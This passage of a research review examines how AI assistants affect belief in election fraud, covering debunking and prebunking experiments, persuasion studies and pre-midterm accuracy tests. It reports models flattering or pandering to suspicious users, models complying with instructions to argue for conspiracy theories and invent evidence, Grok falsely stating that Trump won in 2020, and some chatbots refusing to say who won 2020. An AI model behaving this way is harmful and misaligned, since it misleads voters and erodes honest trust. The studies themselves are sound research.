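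Belief in the integrity of American elections rose by 9.6 points on a 100-point scale relative to the comparison group, and belief in the integrity of the 2020 election rose by 10.9. Among people who started below the midpoint, belief rose by about 15 points. Two weeks later, after Trump's victory, roughly a third of the effect remained. This estimate is cautious because Stagnaro and colleagues assumed that anyone who missed the follow-up had gone back to their original view.

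The course shows that people can change beliefs about election fraud that they have held for years, but it does not show that many of them would choose to study the subject. The researchers excluded anyone who did not want to take part in a long study, and they acknowledge that the remaining participants may have been unusually open to new information.

For an ordinary voter who doubts a count, the best-supported correction is a short account of how officials check votes in that place, and a local official is a good person to give it. Prebunking does not require a politician willing to contradict their own side, and researchers have even had AI write it. But when a particular defeat is in dispute, it is worth quoting allies of the loser who confirm the result, since they produced the largest change in Republicans' views of who had won in 2020. Hearing a correction once is likely to matter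 for days or weeks, not years, so the message needs repeating, particularly around the vote and during a slow count. Getting sceptics to listen even once is harder, and most of the studies that changed their minds had paid them for their attention.

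## Can a conversation with an AI assistant reduce fraud beliefs?

An AI assistant can ask someone which fraud accusation they find convincing and respond to that one, whereas a poster or fact-check gives every reader the same answer. In 2024 this looked like a promising way to change stubborn false beliefs of all kinds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, explain why they believed it, and rate their belief from 0 to 100. The researchers gave the answers to GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" each person to change their mind. Three rounds of conversation reduced belief by about a fifth on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. Participants also became more doubtful about conspiracy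 theories they had not discussed.

The published data later turned out to contain errors. The researchers had applied their exclusion rules inconsistently, and a coding mistake had added stray rows to the public dataset. *Science* issued a formal warning in June 2026, summarised in Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. In September Costello and colleagues released corrected data on 2,044 believers, which showed the same reduction in belief of about a fifth. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

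Later experiments suggest that the conversations work mainly by presenting facts. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, and the effect persisted in most of them. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and has tried the method on antisemitic conspiracy theories, attributes the effect mainly to the factual content of the replies. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations worked whether people thought they were talking to a machine or a human expert.

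Election fraud is a harder test for an AI assistant than most conspiracy theories because many politicians have told their supporters that the 2020 election was stolen, while few promote theories such as a faked Moon landing.

### Prebunking by chatbot before the 2024 election

The largest test on elections is Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues' *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (2026). The team surveyed 5,432 registered American voters between 24 October and 4 November 2024, and 4,385 of them again between 11 and 15 November, after Donald Trump won. Each voter first rated their belief in election rumours and their confidence in the count on scales from 0 to 10.

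A computer then assigned each voter to one of two rumours. One was that noncitizens had voted in Arizona and Nevada in numbers that could change results, and the other was that electoral rolls were full of dead people and voters supposedly 150 years old. About half the voters received prebunking on their rumour. The rest received material about making a plan to vote and about the voting rights of people with criminal convictions. Roughly nine in ten got their material from a chatbot, and the others read articles. Everyone then read two published articles that promoted the rumours and answered the questions again.

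OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the articles and powered the chatbot. The chatbot's first stage classified each voter's message, for example as a question, a disagreement or an attempt to trick the system. The second tracked the conversation's place in a fixed script. The third wrote the reply, using the text of the prebunking articles and facts mostly from the federal cybersecurity agency. Voters could object and ask questions, but the script always returned the conversation to the two rumours.

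The table shows how much prebunking changed the answers, compared with the unrelated material.

| | Belief in the targeted rumours: same day | Belief in the targeted rumours: after the election | Confidence in the national count: same day | Confidence in the national count: after the election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | −0.320 | −0.200 | +0.163 | +0.077 |
| Democrats | −0.291 | −0.066 | +0.111 | +0.094 |
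| Independents | −0.296 | −0.350 | +0.135 | +0.070 |
| Republicans | −0.313 | −0.192 | +0.245 | +0.056 |

In the post-election results, only the falls in rumour belief among all voters and among independents were statistically significant. On the same day, belief fell by nearly the same amount in every party, so Republicans did not reject the prebunking. But they had started at about 7 out of 10, so a fall of 0.3 left a typical Republican still believing the rumours.

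Part of the effect of prebunking was to stop the articles that promoted the rumours from increasing belief in them. After reading the articles, people without prebunking believed the rumours slightly more than before, by 0.19 points, while people with prebunking believed them slightly less, by 0.13.

Prebunking also reduced belief in rumours on the subject a voter had not discussed, by 0.48 points on the day and 0.44 after the election. This is surprising, because the fact-check of the Arizona printer dispute did not change beliefs about other subjects. The most likely reason is that the chatbot and the articles drew on general facts about how officials secure elections. But the study did not detect any increase in voters' confidence that officials would count their own ballot or their county's ballots correctly. Most voters were probably not worried about those counts to begin with.

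### How the winner effect hid the gain in confidence

Prebunking raised confidence in the national count by 0.163 points before the election, but by only 0.077 afterwards, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Linegar and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the winner effect, in which the winning side's supporters become more trusting once they know the result. Before the vote, Republicans were 0.18 points less confident than similar Democrats who had started at the same level. After it, they were 0.82 points more confident, a swing of about one point, which is six times prebunking's pre-election gain.

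Participants saw Trump win whether or not they had received prebunking, so the swing should not have favoured either group. But it almost doubled the margin of error, because people's answers now depended heavily on something the experiment had not changed. The true effect after the election could be anything from just below zero to about 0.21, a range that includes the full original gain. The study therefore cannot show whether the gain disappeared or persisted but became too hard to detect.

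The winner effect may not be the full explanation, because a gain in confidence also faded in an earlier study by the same team. In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024), the researchers showed 4,293 voters prebunking articles about five election rumours, without a chatbot. Belief in the rumours fell by about half a point, and confidence in the national count rose by 0.19. A week later, the effect on rumour belief was smaller but still detectable, while the effect on confidence was no longer detectable. The study took place before the election, so the result could not have caused this change.

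Trump's victory also meant that the voters who doubted the count most had won. The Democrats who lost had begun with an average confidence of 8.4 out of 10. The experiment therefore can't show whether a conversation in October would help a suspicious voter accept defeat in November, the question that matters for losers' consent.

### Why an article did about as well

Linegar and colleagues expected the chatbot to work better than the articles. The chatbot's estimated effect on election confidence was somewhat larger, but the two did about equally well on rumours. The article group had only 624 people, compared with 4,808 in the chatbot group, so the study could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

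One explanation is that both formats contained the same information. Another is that many people hardly used the chatbot. Of those assigned to it, 31% sent fewer than three messages. When the researchers excluded these people, along with anyone who had skipped past the articles, the fall in rumour belief grew from 0.32 to 0.46 points. The larger figure is probably not an accurate estimate of the effect of a full conversation, because people who engaged may have been more open to persuasion than those who didn't. Among Republicans, 71% engaged with the chatbot when it discussed voting plans and voting rights, but only 64% did when it challenged fraud claims.

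Articles, the cheaper format, may be good enough for a government office with a limited budget. The 2024 study found that articles written entirely by AI worked as well as those people had helped refine, so an office could publish a page about a new rumour within hours, although someone should still check it.

### Arguing with people who believe the 2020 election was stolen

Many of the voters in Linegar and colleagues' study had no strong belief in fraud. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that specifically recruited Republicans who endorsed fraud claims about 2020. The experiments took place before the 2024 election and included 1,802 participants.

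Participants rated how likely it was that fraud had changed the result, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then explained their views in their own words, a model condensed each explanation into a single claim, and participants rated how certain they were of that claim. Some went on to talk with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to persuade them based on their own reasoning. In the first experiment, others talked with a version that also had a summary of their personal values and was instructed to appeal to those values without revealing that it had the summary.

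The first experiment compared both versions with a model that told people they were wrong but gave no evidence or argument. The second kept this comparison and added a group who debated whether cats or dogs make better companions.

In the first experiment, the conversation without the appeal to values produced a larger drop than bare contradiction did, by 3.7 points in belief that fraud had changed the result and by 4.1 points in people's certainty about their own claim. In the second, the drops were 3.6 and 4.4 points larger than after the debate about pets. Bare contradiction had no detectable effect on either measure compared with the debate about pets, but it may have had some effect on belief that fraud had changed the result, for which the estimate was 2.3 points.

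The evidence is weaker for the tailored conversation that appealed to values, whose effects of 2.4 and 2.2 points could be due to chance, although the study's abstract presents both tailored conversations as successful. Information about someone's values does not seem to have made the model more persuasive than information about their reasons.

These changes are small. At the end of the experiments, belief averaged a little under 80 out of 100 in the comparison groups and about 76 after the conversations, so the average participant was still fairly sure that fraud had decided the election. That is a relative drop of about 5%, compared with 20% for the mixture of conspiracy theories in the 2024 study. These believers may have moved less because their party's leader had been alleging fraud for four years, but the researchers didn't test that.

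Stagnaro and colleagues' four-day course had about three times as large an effect on conservative Republicans' beliefs about the 2020 election. The comparison is rough because the questions and participants differed, but it suggests that the amount of material people work through matters more than whether they receive it in a conversation. In Hopkins and colleagues' first experiment, showing the exchange in a chat window rather than on an ordinary survey page also made no detectable difference.

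The conversations changed people's minds about 2020 but did not make them more likely to expect officials to count the 2024 votes fairly. This seriously limits their use in helping losers accept future defeats. However, the second experiment found no sign that the conversations made people less likely to vote, a side effect Cao and Athey had found with a reassuring message in 2022.

According to the abstract, the most convinced people changed most, but the supplementary results are mixed. In the first experiment, belief that fraud changed the result fell by 4.2 points among the "die-hards" and 3.3 among the rest. But another analysis of the same experiment found a weaker effect among people with higher initial belief, and a third found no reliable relationship between initial belief and the size of the effect. The safest reading is that strong believers moved about as much as others, which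 is still better than many people would have expected.

During the chat in the first experiment, 15% of participants in the conversation without the appeal to values dropped out, compared with 7% of those who were only contradicted. Some may have left because they disliked what they were reading. When the researchers assumed that none of the dropouts had changed their minds, the effect on belief about the 2020 election stayed almost the same in the first experiment and shrank to 2.9 points in the second.

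Conway (2025), in *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, found no effect. Most of the 15 people who discussed fraud with ChatGPT did not change their views. A study this small could easily miss a change of three or four points. It also had problems that a larger study could share, including unsupported claims and replies that strayed from the instructions.

### Could an assistant help in the days after a vote?

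By 2024, courts, journalists and officials had examined the 2020 election for years, and a model could learn their findings in training. No such record exists the morning after an election. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied two shootings that posed the same problem, the attempt to kill Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

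The team recruited people within eleven days of the first event and eight days of the second. It analysed those who held conspiratorial views, 472 after the first event and 1,042 after the second. Half talked to a Google Gemini model instructed to talk them out of these views, a quarter read a list of 15 checked facts about the event, and a quarter debated cats and dogs. The conversations about the shootings lasted about seven minutes on average.

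Talking with the AI lowered people's belief in their own theory about the attempt on Trump by 7.0 points out of 100, and about Kirk's death by 7.5 points, compared with the debate about pets. Compared with the list of facts, the reductions were 5.6 and 6.5 points. The effect did not differ reliably between the parties, even though both events were intensely political.

This seems to conflict with Linegar and colleagues' finding that an article did about as well as a chatbot. The results probably differ because their articles addressed the exact rumours people were about to read, whereas the list of facts described the shooting in general and may have left out whatever a particular reader found suspicious. A conversation may help mainly by finding the right facts for each person. An article can include those facts too if everyone has heard the same rumour, but there may be dozens of rumours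 in the confusion after an election.

The model's replies were also different when there was little evidence to draw on. Almost nothing was public about the man who shot at Trump, and the share of the model's sentences that used facts and logic was about ten percentage points lower than in conversations about older conspiracy theories. More of its sentences urged caution while so much was unknown, recommended credible sources or asked people what would change their minds. The researchers did not vary these approaches, so nobody knows which of them worked.

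Costello, Rabb and colleagues suggest that new beliefs are easier to change because people do not yet hold them firmly. The effects here were larger than in *Dialogues on Democracy*, which fits that idea. But the 2024 study also changed beliefs about events decades old, so the age of a belief cannot explain the difference alone.

An assistant can explain more in advance about an election than about a shooting, because the rules for counting postal votes exist long before polling day, while nobody could have known the gunman's motives beforehand. Lockhart and colleagues' video about slow counting in Arizona shows that explaining the process can restore some trust.

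Reducing suspicion does not necessarily make people accept the official account, though. Trust in the official explanation did not detectably rise after the assassination attempt on Trump, when hardly any explanation existed. In the Kirk experiment, it rose by 5.1 points compared with the debate about pets, but not clearly more than among people who read the list of facts. This suggests that an assistant could calm some suspicions during an election count but might do little to increase acceptance until officials publish a result it can explain.

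Models can also be wrong about recent events. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, Gemini wrongly told people that he had not been killed, presumably because its training ended before his death. A similar mistake about who had just won an election could do real damage, although an assistant that searches the web is less likely to make it.

Some early suspicions are correct. A voter who thought on election night in 2020 that the figures from Antrim County, Michigan, looked wrong would have been right. A model instructed to talk people out of such suspicions might have argued against the truth. Costello, Rabb and colleagues recognise this problem and hope that AI would fail to persuade people when a conspiracy is real, at least if evidence for it is available, but their experiments could not test this.

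The effect on later beliefs was uncertain. Two months after the first assassination attempt on Trump, a gunman hid on his property. People who had talked to the model about the first attempt were less likely to think the truth about the second would stay hidden. But the conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a shooting at a Michigan church a few weeks later. A conversation about one disputed election may therefore not reduce someone's fraud beliefs about the next.

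### What the experiments had that ordinary assistants lack

The main limit of all this research is that the researchers told their systems to persuade. An ordinary assistant answers a question and leaves the user to decide what to ask next. It will usually correct a false claim, but it has no instruction to keep returning to the subject. The researchers also often told the models what a person believed, how strongly and why before the conversation began, whereas an ordinary assistant has to infer this from a question such as "was it rigged?"

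Costello, Pelrine and colleagues showed in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) that an AI instructed to persuade can also promote conspiracy beliefs.

Linegar and colleagues also gave their chatbot checked facts and kept it to a script. Hopkins and colleagues' prompts contained no such facts, but their model was discussing an election that others had already investigated thoroughly. Without that support, an AI fact-check can do harm. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) found that ChatGPT 3.5's fact-checks could make people worse at telling true political headlines from false ones. That model is long out of date, but the finding shows that an AI's verdict alone does not guarantee better judgement.

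Both large election experiments also used models that are now more than two years old. Current models can search the web and probably argue better. If facts account for most of the persuasion, better arguing may add little, and the main benefit of newer models will come from finding accurate information about the relevant county or polling place.

Participants were also paid members of survey panels, so they had a financial reason to discuss election fraud with a chatbot. Even so, almost a third of Linegar and colleagues' chatbot group sent no more than two messages. Voters who aren't being paid can stop at the first reply they dislike, or may never start a conversation.

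Distrust of the assistant could weaken the effect further. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. It persuaded people less when they had first read a warning that its training data favoured the other party. A politician could easily post a similar warning to get supporters to ignore what an assistant says about an election.

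## Can an assistant create or deepen fraud beliefs?

The models that weakened fraud beliefs in experiments were instructed to persuade, and someone can instruct a model to promote those beliefs instead. An assistant could also create or deepen fraud beliefs by agreeing with a user who already feels cheated, or because its owner has biased its answers.

### Models told to argue for a conspiracy theory

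In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 then discussed the theory with a model instructed to argue for or against it. In three of the experiments, the instructions also allowed the model to invent evidence. The conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes, and participants then rated their belief again.

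The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. It raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance. The second experiment found similar effects with the ordinary GPT-4o, because its safeguards almost never stopped it from arguing for a conspiracy theory.

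| Average change in belief, in points | Model argued for the theory | Model argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to stay truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. This cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds and hardly affected the model's ability to argue against a theory. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and often argued against the theory as it set out the facts.

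Belief still rose a little on average, because a model can mislead people by choosing true statements selectively. A model arguing that American elections are rigged could cite many real problems. For example, it could say that Antrim County reported wrong figures in 2020 and that ballot printers failed in Maricopa County in 2022, without mentioning what investigators later found.

The fourth experiment used four of the most advanced models of the time, with their developers' normal safeguards. When told to argue for the conspiracy theory, Claude, Gemini and Grok did so in 88% to 97% of conversations, but GPT-5.2 did so in only 21%. It usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points among participants assigned to hear the case for it. This shows that a developer can build a capable model that resists such instructions.

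Correction worked well. After the first experiment, the researchers told people that the model might have misled them, and a second model rebutted the first one's false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. But this correction came within minutes and included an admission of deception. Someone using a chatbot to spread fraud claims during a disputed count would be unlikely to provide such a correction.

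Participants were poor at noticing that the model was misleading them. In the first two experiments, they rated its arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted a theory than when it argued against one. They were more cautious about sharing the theories. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote imaginary social media posts before and after the conversation. The share willing to post in support of a theory fell by 24 percentage points when the model argued against it, but rose by less than 10 points when any of the models argued for it. Such a chatbot may therefore lead more people to believe a fraud claim privately than to spread it.

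The study was not specifically about elections. Participants chose their own theories, which ranged from the Kennedy assassination to the Moon landing. The findings probably apply to election fraud too, since a false story about a vote count is at least as plausible as a faked Moon landing and harder for an ordinary person to check. The participants most resemble voters who have heard an accusation of fraud and are unsure whether to believe it. The study cannot show how an assistant would affect people who firmly trust the count, or how much it would strengthen the beliefs of people already convinced of fraud.

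### Persuading voters, and the cost to accuracy

Two large studies published in December 2025 tested whether AI can change ordinary political opinions. One, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025, in *Nature*), reported experiments on elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. More than 2,300 Americans talked with a model that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the promoted candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. It adds that political advertising usually changes vote choices by less than one percentage point.

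Much of the persuasive effect came from factual arguments. In Canada, talking to a model that promoted the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, increased the share of people intending to vote for him by 7.2 percentage points. When the researchers told the model to avoid facts and evidence, the increase was only 2.5 points.

The researchers told the models to stay factual, but models promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Another AI model did the fact-checking, and it could have been biased. Lin and colleagues compared its judgements with those of professional fact-checkers on a separate set of articles and found a correlation of 0.79. They also asked 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans about its ratings of 80 statements from the American experiment, and on average this group agreed with every rating.

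Political bias is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. However, some of the "inaccuracy" was ordinary one-sided campaigning rather than factual error. For example, a passage praising Harris's openness scored 0 out of 100 largely because it was subjective.

More relevant to election results, the fact-checking could also miss passages that encouraged doubt about elections while saying little that anyone could call false. In one conversation that was supposed to be about a candidate, the model promoting Trump moved from whether people could trust him to elections, and suggested it was "worth pondering whether the system itself is robust enough" to trust. The fact-checker gave the passage 90 out of 100. One example does not show how often this happened.

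The much larger *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Models were most persuasive when they gave people a lot of information. A model's persuasive effect was 8.3 points when it was just told to be as persuasive as possible, and 10.6 points when it was told to concentrate on facts and evidence. But the facts-and-evidence instruction also reduced accuracy. With one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others.

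The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by about 16 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. David Rand, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American (*AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*) that a model which runs out of accurate evidence starts "grasping at straws and making up claims". A model arguing that a sound election was stolen would run out of accurate evidence very quickly.

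However, when Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but changed opinions no more than before. The number of claims seems to matter more than whether they are true. This helps explain why Costello and colleagues found that promoting and debunking conspiracy theories worked about equally well.

A developer's safeguards are only a partial defence. Hackenburg and colleagues had a small, freely available model write several replies, and a second model chose the one most likely to persuade. This made the small model at least as persuasive as GPT-4o, so a campaign or a foreign government would not need a leading AI company's help.

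Neither study asked about fraud or about accepting a result. The American experiment moved opinions of Trump and Harris by 2 or 3 points, while a smaller one on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs had an effect of 10 points or more. People usually have firmer opinions about presidential candidates than about a ballot proposal. Beliefs about the 2020 election are probably also firm by now, which fits the small changes Hopkins and colleagues produced in the opposite direction. People would be easier to persuade about a new rumour concerning an unfamiliar county.

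So far, the evidence for this kind of persuasion comes from experiments. Researchers recruited the participants and wrote the instructions, and Nature Asia (2025) notes that people in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. Outside a study, someone promoting fraud claims would first have to get voters to talk to the chatbot. People who already use an assistant every day would need no such encouragement, so ordinary assistants' tendency to agree with users may matter more.

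### When an assistant agrees with a suspicious user

Agreeable chatbots can make political opinions stronger. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people more extreme and more certain of their views, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased, but thought the ones that disagreed with them were highly biased. One-sided facts explained the change in opinions, while validation explained why people enjoyed the conversations.

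These chatbots may have been more agreeable than the assistants people normally use. But *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), which asked people to discover a rule about numbers, found no detectable difference between a default chatbot and one instructed to confirm the user's guess. Both tended to offer examples that fitted what the person already believed. People became more confident without getting closer to the answer, because they never saw the examples that would have proved them wrong.

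*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) had much more reassuring results. According to the abstract, which Human Progress quotes, 1,500 people faced decisions in 30 situations from economics and the social sciences. The AI's advice flattered users and favoured what they already leaned towards, but on average it moved them away from those leanings. Most of the experts surveyed had predicted otherwise. However, a more sycophantic version of the chatbot increased people's certainty by almost a fifth of a standard deviation.

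These results may be compatible, because a reply that favours the user's view can still include a few points the user had not considered, and those points may be enough to make them less extreme. In the number puzzle, confirming examples took the place of useful ones, and in the political experiments one-sided facts caused the change. What an assistant leaves out therefore probably matters more than how warmly it replies. An assistant is unlikely to do much damage if it tells a voter whose candidate lost that their worry is understandable and then explains how officials checked the ballots, but it could do a lot if it gives them a friendly list of suspicious events without explaining them.

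The most direct test on election claims is *AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026). In January and February 2026, the researchers had ChatGPT and Grok debate elections, immigration and vaccines with simulated users played by another AI model. The users had five political outlooks, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, but didn't state their ideology outright. The researchers then asked both assistants whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election.

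ChatGPT explicitly answered "no" in about 60% to 70% of its conversations with the users furthest to the right, compared with more than 85% for centrists and liberals. Grok's figures ranged from about 65% for the users furthest to the right to about 75% for liberals. The assistants also expressed different levels of confidence that the 2020 election had been secure, depending on the user.

Many of the softer answers were still correct. In these, the assistant typically mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" and then said that investigators had found no evidence, or replied that there was no credible evidence of widespread fraud. The problem is that a suspicious user was less likely to get a plain denial than one who had no doubts.

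ChatGPT was firmer about vaccines. When the researchers asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, it answered "no" almost every time, whatever the simulated user's politics. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that questions about elections leave more room for hedging. They also found that the assistants conceded most to users who sounded irritable and confrontational, as many voters will just after their side loses.

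*AI Pandering* also reports that the assistants moved towards users' initial views in 60% to 90% of conversations across the three subjects, but many of those views had nothing to do with fraud. The mainstream conservative user, for example, believed that elections should be secure, transparent and trusted by both parties, which an assistant could accept without endorsing any accusation. Even the user furthest to the right was told to argue that elections were vulnerable to manipulation, not that the 2020 election had been stolen.

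Bisbee and colleagues call their estimates a ceiling, because simulated users express their politics more clearly and consistently than most real people do. But real users can also influence the answers they get. MIT researchers who studied about 16 million AI answers about elections concluded that models "can be sensitive to steering", and that responding helpfully to a user's direction may conflict with staying neutral (reported by Fortune, 2025).

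A theoretical model in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* suggests that people can only partly correct for an AI's flattery. Users who expect the AI to tilt its advice towards what they want to hear can discount the predictable part of the tilt, but they still learn less because its answers depend less on the facts. Users who don't expect the tilt mistake the AI's agreement for information. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes another model, in which even a perfectly rational user can become steadily more confident in a false idea through repeated conversations with a sycophantic AI. Neither model shows how often these effects occur in real people.

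Companies also have a reason to tolerate some sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* studied personal conflicts and found that people trusted and preferred models that took their side, even though those models made them less willing to repair relationships. If an assistant contradicts a losing party's voters about fraud, they may switch to a competitor that doesn't.

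The evidence on sycophancy is closer to ordinary use than the evidence on deliberate persuasion, because ChatGPT and Grok gave their softer answers without being told to. But the users in that test were simulated, and the people who became more certain in other experiments were not discussing whether an election was stolen. No one has tested whether real voters become more convinced of fraud after an ordinary conversation with an assistant.

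### Changing the answers for everyone

Hidden instructions can make a model more partisan. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had Democrats and Republicans make political decisions with help from a standard chatbot or one with a liberal or conservative bias. The researchers created the bias by adding text such as "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat" to everything a participant typed, according to PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI*. They did not tell participants that the chatbot might be biased. A University of Washington summary reports that supporters of both parties were more likely to lean the same way as their chatbot.

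One task used obscure subjects, such as a 1900 wildlife law, because few people would already have an opinion about them. Accusations in the first days after a vote often concern machines or procedures that are just as unfamiliar.

Outside experiments, the best-documented assistant is Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It replies publicly on the social network X, so anyone can see and record its mistakes. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found that users often ask it to verify other people's posts.

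The clearest false claim about a past result came in November 2025, when a user on X asked about the 2020 presidential election and Grok replied that it believed Trump had won (Claridge, 2025, *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot falsely claims Trump won*). This happened in ordinary use, and no researcher had instructed the model to argue for fraud. We can't tell the cause from the reply alone. Someone at xAI could have biased the model, or the answer could have come from the wording of the question or from false claims in the posts Grok draws on.

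An earlier case involved more direct interference. In February 2025, Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Trump spread misinformation. xAI's chief engineer blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). If that account is right, one employee altered political answers for everyone using Grok without an order from the company's owner. The change suppressed criticism of two politically powerful men but did not promote a fraud claim.

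In July 2025, xAI instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, concluded that Grok's instructions, its training and the material it collects probably all contributed. An owner who adds a short instruction to make an assistant less cautious could therefore unintentionally make it repeat fraud claims.

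X has sometimes responded to criticism of Grok's election answers, as in August 2024, when it changed the chatbot after five US states complained about wrong ballot deadlines (Fernando, 2024, *Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot*). The wrong deadlines look like an ordinary error rather than an attempt to influence the vote. Other companies' chatbots were overcautious at the time, and the Brennan Center noted that some refused to say who won the 2020 election.

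Assistants sometimes give answers their owners might not like. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Own AI Grok Accuses Him Of Spreading ‘Election-Related Misinformation’* reports that Grok, when asked whether Musk had misled the public, replied that there was "substantial evidence" he had spread misinformation on subjects including elections. The Daily Beast's *Trump Brutally Fact-Checked by Truth Social’s New AI Tool* reports that the AI search tool on Trump's social network, Truth Social, rejected the claim that the 2020 election was stolen. The tool was built on technology from the company Perplexity. Truth Social was using a model trained by someone else, and may not have tried to change its answers.

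These cases show that an assistant can endorse a false result in ordinary use, and that someone inside a company can tilt the assistant's political answers. None shows an owner deliberately making an assistant promote fraud claims, and no one measured whether readers believed the answers. The experiments by Costello and colleagues suggest that many models would comply if an owner tried this.

Outsiders might not notice a bias introduced during an assistant's training. Journalists could connect the July 2025 change in Grok's instructions to its later behavior because xAI publishes those instructions. A bias from training wouldn't appear in any instructions, so researchers would have to look for it by asking the assistant the same questions repeatedly over time.

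A government that had falsified a count could use the same control to reassure losing voters. Surveys would then record their acceptance of the false result as confidence in elections.

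## How accurate are assistants about elections, and could their mistakes damage trust?

An assistant can also mislead people when nobody intends it to. Several organisations measured how often this happens before the 2026 US midterms, and news reports gave error rates from 0% to 48%. The 48% figure comes from a misreading of one test. The other figures are real but measure different things, and none of the tests measured whether wrong answers made people trust the election less.

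### The tests before the 2026 midterms

The lowest figure comes from States United's *AI and Elections*, a test of ChatGPT and the AI answers in Google's search engine. In autumn 2025, the researchers asked about voter registration and election dates in six states. In early 2026, they asked a longer list of questions, mostly about three states, including who was running and how officials count votes.

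A harder test came in June 2026 from *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation. The researchers asked six models 15 practical questions about each of ten states, in English and Spanish. They picked the states partly for recent rule changes, lawsuits and past controversies. A language model looked for mistakes in each answer, and a team of seven analysts then graded it.

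In October, the consultancy Dewey Square Group asked seven chatbots real voters' questions on behalf of a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. NPR published the results in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises them.

The Washington Post had six chatbots write voter guides for addresses in every US county, and Schaul and Duncan (2026) analysed more than 3,000 of the guides in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI asked four chatbots over 3,100 questions about the news, including some about elections.

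| Test | Subject | Systems | What counted as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States United, September–October 2025 | Registration and election dates | ChatGPT, Google AI | Any false claim | 8.2% ChatGPT, 6.9% Google AI |
| States United, January–February 2026 | Registration, voting, candidates, counting | ChatGPT, Google AI | Any false claim | 0% |
| Forum AI, published May 2026 | Elections in the news | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
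| de la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | State voting rules | GPT-5.5, Gemini, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek, Meta's Muse Spark | Wrong or outdated answer | 12% English, 18% Spanish |
| Dewey Square Group, October 2026 | How, when and where to vote | ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, two Google search products | Wrong or outdated answer | 13.9% |
| Schaul and Duncan, October 2026 | Voter guide for one address | Six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Alexa+ | Wrong congressional district | 22% of guides that named a district |

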